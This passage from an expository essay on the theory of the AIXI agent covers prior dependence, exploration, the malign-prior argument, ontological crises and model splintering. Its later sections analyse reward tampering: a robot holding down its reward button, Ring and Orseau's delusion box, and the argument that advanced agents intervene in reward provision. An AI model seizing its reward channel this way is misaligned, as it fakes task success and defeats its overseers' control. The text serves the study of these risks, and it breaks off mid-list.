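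For an agent that acts, normalisation can also hide danger. Suppose AIXI stands at the cliff and can earn 0.6 per step by staying there. If it jumps, programs with 99% of the weight stop printing, and the remaining 1% predict a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. With discounts that add up to 1, the recursive value of jumping is 0.01, so the agent stays. Normalisation drops the programs that stop printing and gives jumping a value of 1, so the agent jumps. Jumping is a disastrous mistake if those programs stopped because the fall is fatal. But if they only failed to make a forecast, the recursive value may needlessly keep the agent from a better reward. The semimeasure is the same in both cases, so the designers need some other reason to choose between the recursive and normalised values.

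## How the choice of universal machine changes AIXI's behaviour

Whichever way the designers treat missing probability, AIXI's values also depend on the weights in the universal mixture ξ, which come from the reference machine. With any reference machine, every action has a value after every history. But these values can differ so much between two machines that an AIXI using one vacuums the flat while an AIXI using the other turns in circles forever.

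Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors in prediction. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so each wrong forecast reduces the weight of the hypotheses that produced it. But an agent sees only what follows the action it took. If it wrongly believes that an action would be disastrous, it avoids the action and never learns that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter constructed two universal machines to show how severe this problem can be.

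### The indifference prior

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and doesn't care about rewards after step m. Leike and Hutter build a new machine U′ from an ordinary reference machine U. U′ treats the first m bits of its random input as a key. At step t, it flips the agent's action only if the t-th bit of the key is 1. The rest of the input is a program for U, which receives only the resulting actions.

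Each bit of the key is a fair coin toss, so the scrambled action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent did. Suppose that under U the first reward is 1 with probability 0.9 after action 0 and 0.3 after action 1. Under U′ the probability is the average of these, 0.6, after either action. The same averaging applies to any series of m percepts, so every policy has the same value and is therefore optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. For a robot with four actions, the key can shift each action by zero to three places in a fixed cycle.

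U′ is still universal, because a key of m zeros leaves every action unchanged. The mixture therefore still contains every environment that rewards vacuuming. Experience doesn't break the tie either, because each step has its own bit of the key.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it has to be tailored to a particular lifetime. The proof fails if the agent's lifetime increases and the machine stays the same. They note that prediction has a similar weakness, because Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule out an error at each of the first m steps if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits.

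### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for agents with no last step. It starts with any computable policy π, such as "always turn", and an environment ν that enforces it. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the original mixture ξ. After the first departure from π, every reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every environment in ξ a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

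Take ε = 0.01 and a robot with the policy "always turn". Its owner finds the turning mildly amusing, so under ξ it is worth 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and vacuuming is worth 0.8. The weights of ν and ξ in the new mixture are in the ratio 100 to 1, or about 0.990 and 0.0099 after rescaling. The robot's expected values are:

| Action | Value under ν | Value under ξ | Value under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
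| Keep turning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vacuum | 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The robot keeps turning and correctly predicts the results. After a million minutes, the weights are still 0.990 and 0.0099, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens while the robot turns. A single reward after vacuuming would refute ν, but the robot never vacuums.

Even if ξ predicted a reward of 1 at every step after vacuuming, vacuuming would be worth only 0.0099 under ξ′. In general, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) under ξ′, so AIXI follows π as long as π is worth more than ε under ξ. It may depart from π once π is worth almost nothing, since it then has little to lose.

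Leike and Hutter can keep AIXI on the chosen policy for as many steps as they like by making ε small enough. With discounting, later steps hardly affect AIXI's value. So for any computable policy, there is a universal machine that brings AIXI's value as close as we like to that policy's value in every environment. One policy guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. An AIXI that copies it earns a third of the available reward, while an agent that tosses a coin earns half.

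AIXI predicts sequences well if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of low rewards later then has no effect. A longer horizon makes it more vulnerable to priors that contain such threats.

The dogmatic machine is also very close to the original by the usual measure. Leike and Hutter calculate that a compiler for running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one needs at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. In pure prediction, a seven-bit compiler raises the limit on wrong guesses about a computable sequence by seven, but the same change of machine makes the robot turn in circles for its whole lifetime.

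### What happens to the optimality results

The score on which no agent can beat AIXI comes from Legg and Hutter, who proposed it in 2007 as a measure of intelligence. For a policy π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν(π), summed over the environments ν,

where V_ν(π) is the policy's value in ν and w_ν is the weight of ν. This sum is the value of π under the mixture ξ. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value under ξ, so it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same weights as the agent.

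AIXI can do extremely badly if the weights used to score it differ from its own. For any AIXI, we can define an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and AIXI's own mixture a weight of 0.001 is also universal. Under this new mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however foolishly it behaves later.

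Leike and Hutter also prove that, if the test stays fixed, some choice of machine makes AIXI score almost as low as an agent that tries to minimise its reward. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some test gives it a score within any chosen margin of the maximum. Comparing two agents by this measure therefore means little until the machine is fixed.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior, which seemed to support AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal as long as the class of environments contains all computable ones.

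If a rival policy does better in some environment than a robot that never leaves its dock, it must do worse in another. There must be a history after which the robot stays in its dock and the rival does something else. We can write a program that replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is to stay in the dock and 0 forever otherwise. The robot earns more reward than the rival in this environment. The program stores only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if neither policy is.

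### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious reply is to rule out perverse machines. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find natural ones without choosing a standard in advance. Müller considered how easily universal machines simulate each other, with shorter compilers making a simulation more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

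Rathmanner and Hutter's test requires a short compiler on an agreed standard machine, and we can make it stricter by also requiring a short compiler in the other direction. The stricter test excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since running U's programs on U′ takes m extra bits. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. One compiler needs only seven bits in the example, and the other needs little more than a description of the original machine, the policy and ε. The test therefore excludes complicated dogmas, but a simple one such as "always turn" passes because its description is very short.

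### Exploring more than AIXI does

Even with a natural universal machine, AIXI doesn't explore enough to find the best policy in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved this for every universal prior, and Leike gives a version of the proof. The proof uses an environment where action β always gives a reward of 1/2, while action α starts a run of zero rewards long enough to use up nearly all the value within the agent's horizon. If AIXI took α infinitely often, its estimates of its own value at those moments would approach zero, because AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. But the weight of the true environment never falls below its starting weight w, and β is worth 1/2 there, so AIXI always expects at least w/2 from its best action. These two results contradict each other, so AIXI must eventually stop trying α.

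If the environment changes after that point so that α leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, AIXI has no way to notice and goes on collecting 1/2 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can achieve this with probability one in all computable environments. However, several agents satisfy one of the weaker versions of asymptotic optimality, whichever reference machine is used.

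The first, Lattimore's BayesExp, explores for a whole horizon whenever it could learn more than a threshold amount by doing so, and otherwise behaves like AIXI. The threshold falls over time. In the turning-robot example, an experiment that settled whether ν or ξ was right would yield about 0.08 bits on average, so BayesExp would eventually try it. Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall over its lifetime goes to zero if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. This condition excludes the quadratic discount 1/t², with which the agent would have to spend a fixed share of its life on a single phase of exploration. No deterministic policy achieves even this weaker kind of optimality with such a discount.

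Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If ν and ξ are the only hypotheses, the robot picks ξ with probability 0.0099 each time, so it first vacuums after about 101 picks on average. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment in the class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. The agent may still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough.

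Sunehag and Hutter achieved asymptotic optimality by making the agent optimistic. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that it hasn't yet ruled out. It then either gets the reward it expected or learns that the hypothesis was wrong. The robot would get nothing for vacuuming under ν and 0.8 under ξ, so an optimistic robot would vacuum at once.

Leike notes that a Bayesian agent can also learn to act optimally from the history of another policy that explores enough, even if its own policy doesn't. For example, if the robot's owner takes over the controls, makes it vacuum and presses the button, this refutes ν and the robot's values return to those under ξ.

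All this exploration means giving up some reward. Leike describes a choice among levers where the first always gives 0.99, one of the 100 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. An agent that has 100 steps and doesn't know which lever gives 1 should pull the first lever every time, which earns 1 less in total than always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other levers before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less.

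The problem is worse when mistakes are permanent. To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, an agent must eventually jump off the cliff in the earlier example, because there might be treasure at the bottom. If there isn't, its reward is 0 forever whatever it does, so every action is equally good and the agent counts as optimal from then on. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the concise statement that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal.

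Leike gets a more useful guarantee by assuming that the agent can recover from past mistakes, meaning that the harm they do fades with time. Under some further conditions on the discount, if an agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, so does the reward it loses per step compared with the best informed policy. Thompson sampling has this property. But the guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent may waste any finite number of steps first. AIXI's caution is also reasonable if jumping really is fatal, and AIXI cannot find out whether its prior is too cautious by reasoning further from the same percepts.

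### Could the prior contain reasoners with goals?

The two bad machines are contrived. But in 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary reference machine might give a lot of weight to hypotheses containing agents that distort predictions on purpose.

The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so it includes short programs that simulate entire universes. Mark Xu's summary of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of very simple rules that produce complex behaviour. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings who work out that people elsewhere make important decisions with the universal prior. They could then arrange for their universe to output the data those people have seen so far, followed by a false continuation at a crucial moment.

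This matters only if the beings' program gets enough weight. Suppose we use the prior to predict a camera's readings. The honest program has to specify our physics and the camera's location in our universe. The beings' program has to specify their physics, the output's location in their universe, and which predictor they are targeting. If the honest program takes 800 bits and the beings' program takes 790, the beings' program has 1,024 times as much weight. Both fit the past readings perfectly, so the data don't change this ratio until their predictions differ. If the lengths are swapped, the beings have almost no influence.

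In the comments on *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano explains why he expects the beings to have the advantage. They could write their message in many places at once, such as giant clumps of matter or the highest-energy events in their universe. He thinks simple output rules are much more likely to read one of these than to read an ordinary camera. The penalty for assuming that a civilisation makes the attempt could also be small. If the probability is only 1%, the penalty is about seven bits.

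The post objects that the beings can't find out which part of their world the program outputs. In its example, each of a machine's 80 instructions can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which gives 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. All of them are compatible with what the beings observe, so intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano replies that they can ignore the rules they can't influence and cover many of the others. The disagreement is about how much weight the controllable rules have compared with the rules that read a camera, which nobody has calculated.

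nostalgebraist's *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't exactly use it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter on the post replies that the beings need only a more efficient algorithm than the predictor they want to influence, and that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency. This reply is most convincing for computable approximations of the prior, which are the only versions anyone could run.

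Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign, because he thought a good predictor would take a simulation seriously only with good reason. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he now finds it not obviously flawed. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The honest program needs bits to pick out such a sensor from stars and dust clouds, while beings who care only about decision-makers need fewer bits because they already have much of this information. But the argument has many requirements, including that the beings' universe is simple and produces intelligent life fairly quickly, and that they have a lot of computing power and care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that such beings control the predictions also loses weight each time a crucial moment passes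 without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it.

Solomonoff's bound still limits the total error, but the errors could fall on the few forecasts that matter most. A comment on Wyeth's post raises a further problem for AIXI. A program can make false predictions about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. If the program predicts zero reward for an action and AIXI believes it, AIXI avoids the action and never tests the prediction. The program would then have the same effect as the dogmatic prior, even though no one chose a strange machine.

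### AIXI as an upper bound in recent work

AIXI's optimality depends on the machine, but some recent papers still describe it as if it didn't. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper about a version of the programming language Lisp, calls AIXI a well-defined upper bound on rational behaviour and says it provably learns to behave rationally faster than any other agent without significant domain knowledge. The turning robot never learns to vacuum, so it is a counterexample to the second claim.

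*Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the model to quantum information, describes the original AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising. Every policy is Pareto optimal. Self-optimising means that the agent's value converges to the optimum in every environment of a class, provided some policy can achieve this for that class. Leike and Hutter point out that no policy can do so for the class of all computable environments. The agent is self-optimising for some narrower classes, such as finite environments in which it can always return to every state, if its horizon keeps growing and its mixture contains only environments of that kind.

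*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents the same optimality results but adds that they can fail for AIXI with a bad prior, such as the dogmatic prior.

*From AGI to ASI* gives an upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, and this bound still holds when the agent and the test use the same machine. We can't infer from it how well AIXI would do in any particular environment, such as a flat with a dusty floor.

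## Why the reward stays defined when the world model changes

The choice of reference machine changes AIXI's values but never leaves it without any. But an agent whose goal refers to objects in its model of the world can lose that goal by learning that the model was wrong. The robot that counted dusty tiles had this problem when the tiles disappeared from its map. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and introduces it with an example from physics.

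Suppose an agent knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It now predicts its sensor readings better, but it can't calculate how well it is meeting its goal.

The designers could forbid the agent to change its model, but then it wouldn't be very powerful. De Blanc instead tries to translate the goal.

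### A map between two corridors

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Each action moves the model from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. A utility function U scores the states of the old model. To score the states of the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution.

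The map φ should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should be an isomorphism, which matches the states one to one and preserves how they behave. If the models are nearly the same, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

To measure how near it is, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and checks how well each model can simulate the other. We translate a state of the new model into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back and compare it with the new model's own prediction. We then repeat the test in the opposite direction, and compare the sensor readings in a similar way. We measure each mismatch as a relative entropy, the quantity used earlier to bound Solomonoff's errors, and a computer searches for the two maps with the smallest total.

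De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima, the best of which gives the map in the second column. The last two columns show that map's effect on the agent's goal and on another possible goal.

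| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which matches de Blanc's intuition. But the models can't simulate each other exactly. In the new model, moving right from the middle place always leads to place 4. If we make the same move through the old model, we start at old place 2 or 3 and arrive at old place 3 or 4. Translating back with de Blanc's φ⁻¹ gives new place 4 a probability of 0.36 and new place 5 a probability of 0.50.

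The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the right end in both models. The other goal is harder because its purpose cannot be inferred from the structure of the two models. If the designers wanted the agent one step from the end because there is a light switch there, the middle place should be worth nothing, but the map gives it half the full score.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought the search for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many philosophical problems were still open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen relative entropy, which changes if we swap the two distributions.

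### Concepts that are sure to survive

We can ask which concepts are certain to have a translation, instead of looking for the best available one. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about two agents that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The observations must be independent once we know the value of either agent's variable. The first agent wants a guarantee that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses.

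The first agent has this guarantee exactly when its variable can be worked out from either observation alone. To see why this is necessary, suppose the second agent uses the first observation as its hidden variable. This is allowed because, once we know the first observation, it gives no further information about the second. The first agent's variable must then be a function of the first observation. The same argument works for the second observation.

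Temperature passes the test for two separate parts of a gas in equilibrium, because either part is enough to determine the temperature, and the details of the two parts are independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's agent could therefore recover its goal from a quantum model that gives the same probabilities for the two parts. A coin's bias fails the test if the observations are two single tosses, because one toss isn't enough to determine the bias. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

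The guarantee that a concept has a counterpart in other models of the same readings can disappear when the agent goes somewhere new. On bare tiles, a cleaning robot might be able to determine whether the floor is dusty using either a camera or a particle counter alone. On a carpet, the camera misses the dust between the fibres, so the robot's old concept of "dusty" no longer has a guaranteed counterpart.

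### What AIXI avoids and what it gives up

AIXI needs no map φ, because its reward is a function of the percept and, as de Blanc noted, the set of possible percept sequences never changes. The utility functions over whole histories that Wyeth and Hutter allow have the same advantage. *Model-based Utility Functions (2011)* points out that the specification of a utility function over the world may match nothing in the model the agent learns, so such a function lacks this advantage.

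The drawback of defining reward this way is that AIXI can't have any other kind of goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a seemingly simple definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and we know only what their outputs mean. A program that predicts a webcam's images perfectly might contain a detailed model of every atom, but we have no general rule for finding the carbon in it. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't work either, because it could put pictures in front of the webcam.

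We could instead restrict the hypotheses to simulated universes made of classical atoms, so that the agent can count the diamonds in every one. According to Arbital, if this agent were in our quantum universe, the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations would be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent's goal would have a value under every hypothesis, but the agent would try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, which doesn't exist.

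De Blanc objected that the reward in AIXI's solution is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about.

### When a goal extends in more than one way

Sometimes the new model contains several things that could replace the old goal. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began to study this problem in 2020 and called it model splintering.

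In his account, a model has features, a range of situations in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. A refinement of a model covers all the old situations and predicts at least as well. A refinement of the ideal gas model might add the size of the molecules and so distinguish a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen, which the ideal gas model treats alike.

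A reward defined on the old features can be extended to new situations. The extension must agree with the original reward wherever a new situation corresponds to an old one, but can give any value elsewhere. There are always many extensions, so Armstrong considers only the natural ones, roughly the simple ones. If these disagree substantially, the reward has splintered.

In the cleaning robot's showroom, a floor looked clean exactly when it was free of dust. "Reward a floor that looks clean" and "reward a floor that is free of dust" are both simple rules, and both fit every reward the robot received there. On a carpet, the two rules can give different rewards, because a quick pass can leave dust under a surface that looks clean.

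Not every new feature causes this trouble. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but the old idea of temperature has led to both a precise quantity in physics and the study of how hot things feel. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that concepts could splinter all the time. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a record length almost every day, so we could always define a goal that reverses at tomorrow's length. Armstrong agrees that such extensions always exist, but he would ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence.

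AIXI usually gives less weight to a program in which the owner's behaviour reverses at an arbitrary future minute, because the program needs extra bits to specify that minute. This does less to separate the rules "looks clean" and "free of dust", since neither contains an arbitrary exception.

Armstrong wants an agent to detect splintering and respond by becoming more cautious or asking for guidance. He used the change from classical to quantum physics to show that AIXI has no such special response. Suppose the classical program is 100 bits shorter than the quantum one, and each new measurement is twice as probable under the quantum program. AIXI starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the classical program. After 110 measurements, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the quantum program. AIXI has only reweighted its hypotheses, as it does after any observation. If both programs predict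 the same rewards, its expected reward doesn't change.

In Armstrong's terms, the features of AIXI's model are always the entries in the history, and only their probabilities change. An alarm for surprising percepts wouldn't fix this. If the owner tosses a coin before each press, the robot gets one bit of surprise every minute, even after it has learned everything it can about the coin.

### Two programs three bits apart

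Suppose two programs fit every reward the robot has received. In one, the owner presses the button if the floor looks clean. In the other, the owner presses it if the floor is free of dust. The second program is three bits longer, so the first has 2³ = 8 times as much weight. If we ignore all other programs, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9.

The robot now meets its first carpet. A quick pass would leave the carpet looking clean but still full of dust, so the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 and the longer one predicts 0. AIXI's expected reward is

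8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9.

The robot could also brush the carpet slowly. This removes the dust but takes twice as long, so both programs predict an average of 0.5 per minute.

| Action | Reward if looks count | Reward if dust counts | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Slow brushing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AIXI treats the question of what the goal means on a carpet as a question about what the button will do there. It weights the possible answers by the length of the programs that predict them, giving shorter programs more weight.

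There is a good case that this solves the problem, because the goal always has a value and the robot can find out what it is. If it makes the quick pass and receives a 0, it drops the shorter program and starts brushing. De Blanc suggested that we might stop distinguishing between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. AIXI makes no such distinction. A commenter on Arbital's article similarly argues that goals defined through perceptions avoid the difficulty, because the agent can relearn what a "programmer" is under the new physics the same way it first learned it.

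AIXI may also ask before it acts, if asking is worth the time. Suppose that, under the longer program, a quick pass grinds the dust into the carpet and the owner never presses the button again. The robot can spend one minute asking the owner, without reward, and both programs predict a truthful answer. With n minutes left and no discounting, the expected totals are:

- 8n/9 if the robot makes quick passes without asking
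- (n − 1) × (8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0.5) = 17(n − 1)/18 if it asks and then does what suits the answer

Asking is better once n is above 17. With an hour left, the robot expects a reward of 55.7 if it asks and 53.3 if it doesn't. So AIXI doesn't need the concept of an ambiguous goal to be careful.

But the programs' lengths also determine how careful AIXI is. If the gap were ten bits instead of three, AIXI would ask only if more than 2,049 minutes (about 34 hours) were left, even though the carpet and the owner's wishes would be the same.

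A difference in program length, whether three bits or ten, is not evidence about what the owner wants. A different universal machine could make the dust program three bits shorter instead, which would lower the expected reward of the quick pass to 1/9. If a wrong guess loses only one minute's reward, the robot can't ask, and each minute counts for less than 7/8 as much as the one before, the robot would then brush slowly forever and never test the quick pass, even if the owner cared only about looks. Leike and Hutter warn that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely, and here a bias of three bits is enough to decide how the robot cleans.

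Simplicity is also a poor guide to what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that has to infer from a person's behaviour both their preferences and how they turn those preferences into actions. An owner who vacuums every Sunday may like clean floors and plan well, or may like dirty floors and always choose the worst way of getting them. Both explanations fit everything the owner does, and the second is only slightly longer because it just reverses the preferences and the planning together. An explanation in which the owner has no preferences and just follows a routine is probably shorter than the first. Observing more of the owner's behaviour doesn't help, so the designers have to add assumptions about what counts as a preference.

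AIXI avoids this result only because it doesn't try to infer preferences. All three explanations can predict the same button presses, and AIXI needs only those predictions. If the owner judges carpets by eye but wants them free of dust, the shorter program predicts every reward correctly, and the robot will never learn that the owner cared about dust.

Arbital adds that translating a goal can itself be a decision about values. An agent that wants diamonds has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon once it learns about neutrons. People face a similar question in deciding whether a chimpanzee is enough like a person to deserve the same concern. When a goal has several possible translations, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of maximising a weighted mixture, as AIXI does. It notes that the agent may then have to work out who the programmers are in its new model.

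### Caution from the same beliefs

AIXI's beliefs still contain the ambiguity, since they give the dust program a weight of 1/9. AIXI loses this information only when it averages the rewards. An agent with the same beliefs and a different decision rule could use it.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent. At 95% pessimism, it takes the most probable programs until their combined weight exceeds 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward under those programs is highest. In the carpet example, the shorter program has a weight of 89%, so the agent also considers the longer one. The worst case is 0 for the quick pass and 0.5 for brushing, so it brushes. The agent can also defer to a human mentor. It always defers if its worst case is 0, and it may if the mentor seems likely to earn much more than its worst case.

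Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. With enough pessimism and a suitable set of programs, the agent will also probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if the designers don't know how to describe it. They acknowledge that the exact agent is intractable.

This caution also depends on program length. If the two programs differed by five bits, the shorter one would have a weight of 32/33, or 97%, and an agent with 95% pessimism would ignore the longer one and make the quick pass. Armstrong objects that a parameter like this gives no useful guidance on how cautious to be, and he wants the agent to become more cautious when its reward splinters.

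That would require the agent to recognise splintering, and Armstrong doesn't claim to have a finished method. In the AXRP interview, he says he doesn't know whether his formalism is useful except as a tool for thinking. He suggests, as one option, adding the logarithms of the competing rewards, which would rule out the quick pass because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. He considers this a placeholder, and it doesn't work well when the candidate goals are direct opposites.

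He also wants the extended goal to be one that a Bayesian agent could have learned. This brings him close to AIXI's defenders, since a weighted average over possible goals would be reasonable if the weights reflected what people want. In the carpet example, the designers would have to supply the odds on whether the owner cares about dust or appearance, because the lengths of the two programs don't provide them.

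## Where the reward signal departs from the intended goal

AIXI's formula has no term for such odds. It adds up the numbers in the reward field, regardless of what put them there. Suppose the robot finds it can push its owner's phone off the sofa and park on it, so that its weight holds the button down. It then receives a 1 every minute, as if it had cleaned perfectly and the owner had pressed the button each time. The two futures contain the same rewards, so the formula gives them the same value.

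The formula does not distinguish earned rewards from corrupted ones, so AIXI pursues whichever has the higher expected total. Suppose cleaning earns a press with probability 0.7 each minute, and reaching the phone takes ten minutes without reward. With n minutes left and no discounting, cleaning is worth 0.7n and the phone is worth n − 10, so the phone is better if at least 34 minutes are left. If there is also a 40% chance that the owner takes the phone back at once and never presses the button again, the phone is worth only 0.6(n − 10). The robot then keeps cleaning and behaves exactly like one whose goal is a clean floor.

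The wiki article *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with the argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes this argument by placing a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action now consists of an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged. The box is part of the environment and can't alter the agent's own calculations, so the setup stays within AIXI's assumptions.

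Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What the box can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | The shortest series of observations that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Guessing the next observation correctly | Something trivial to predict |
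| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many environments as possible | Nothing it couldn't have worked out already |

The first three agents use the box. For the reward-seeker, let p be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward per step it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.7, it does so by the time it is about 77% sure that the box exists.

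The goal-seeker may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the box can produce the right observations in one step and the honest route takes five, a probability of 1/16 is enough. The prediction-seeker gains because it soon learns to predict a simple program's output without error, whereas it keeps making errors about the real world, which is complicated.

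The reward-seeker only has to overwrite its reward and can leave its other observations alone, so it still knows what is happening around it. The other two have to replace their observations. Ring and Orseau think these two resemble human drug users more closely, since they blind themselves to the world.

The knowledge-seeker gets its utility from histories it considered improbable, because those refute the most hypotheses. It can't learn anything about the outside world from its own program for the delusion box, so an ideal version has no reason to leave the box switched on. It also has no reason to do a task its designers might want done, such as cleaning a floor. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* makes the general objection that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, and that designers need a method that works for the goals they actually have.

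Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have full proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the delusion box exists, but AIXI may not explore that much. If AIXI had a dogmatic prior that made it expect zero reward after any experiment with the box, it would never try the box.

### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

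A real agent would have to find such a shortcut for itself, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced one would. They first suppose that the designers have something better than any real reward signal, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, and a computer sends the number to the agent as its reward.

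Two hypotheses explain all the rewards so far. In the distal hypothesis, the reward is the number on the display. In the proximal hypothesis, it is the number the camera sees. They predict the same rewards until something comes between the display and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows a different number. It then receives a 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because the rewards do come through the camera.

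The argument depends on six assumptions. Michael Cohen explains them in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and defends them one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Assumption 1 is that the agent can think of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person can. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds working out what raises the score. AIXI meets this assumption because it considers every program as a hypothesis.

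**Assumption 2** is that the agent weighs the pros and cons of finding out more, and acts accordingly. AIXI does this too, as in the example with the two levers. The pessimistic agent that Cohen designed with Hutter doesn't, since it may defer to its mentor instead of running a test.

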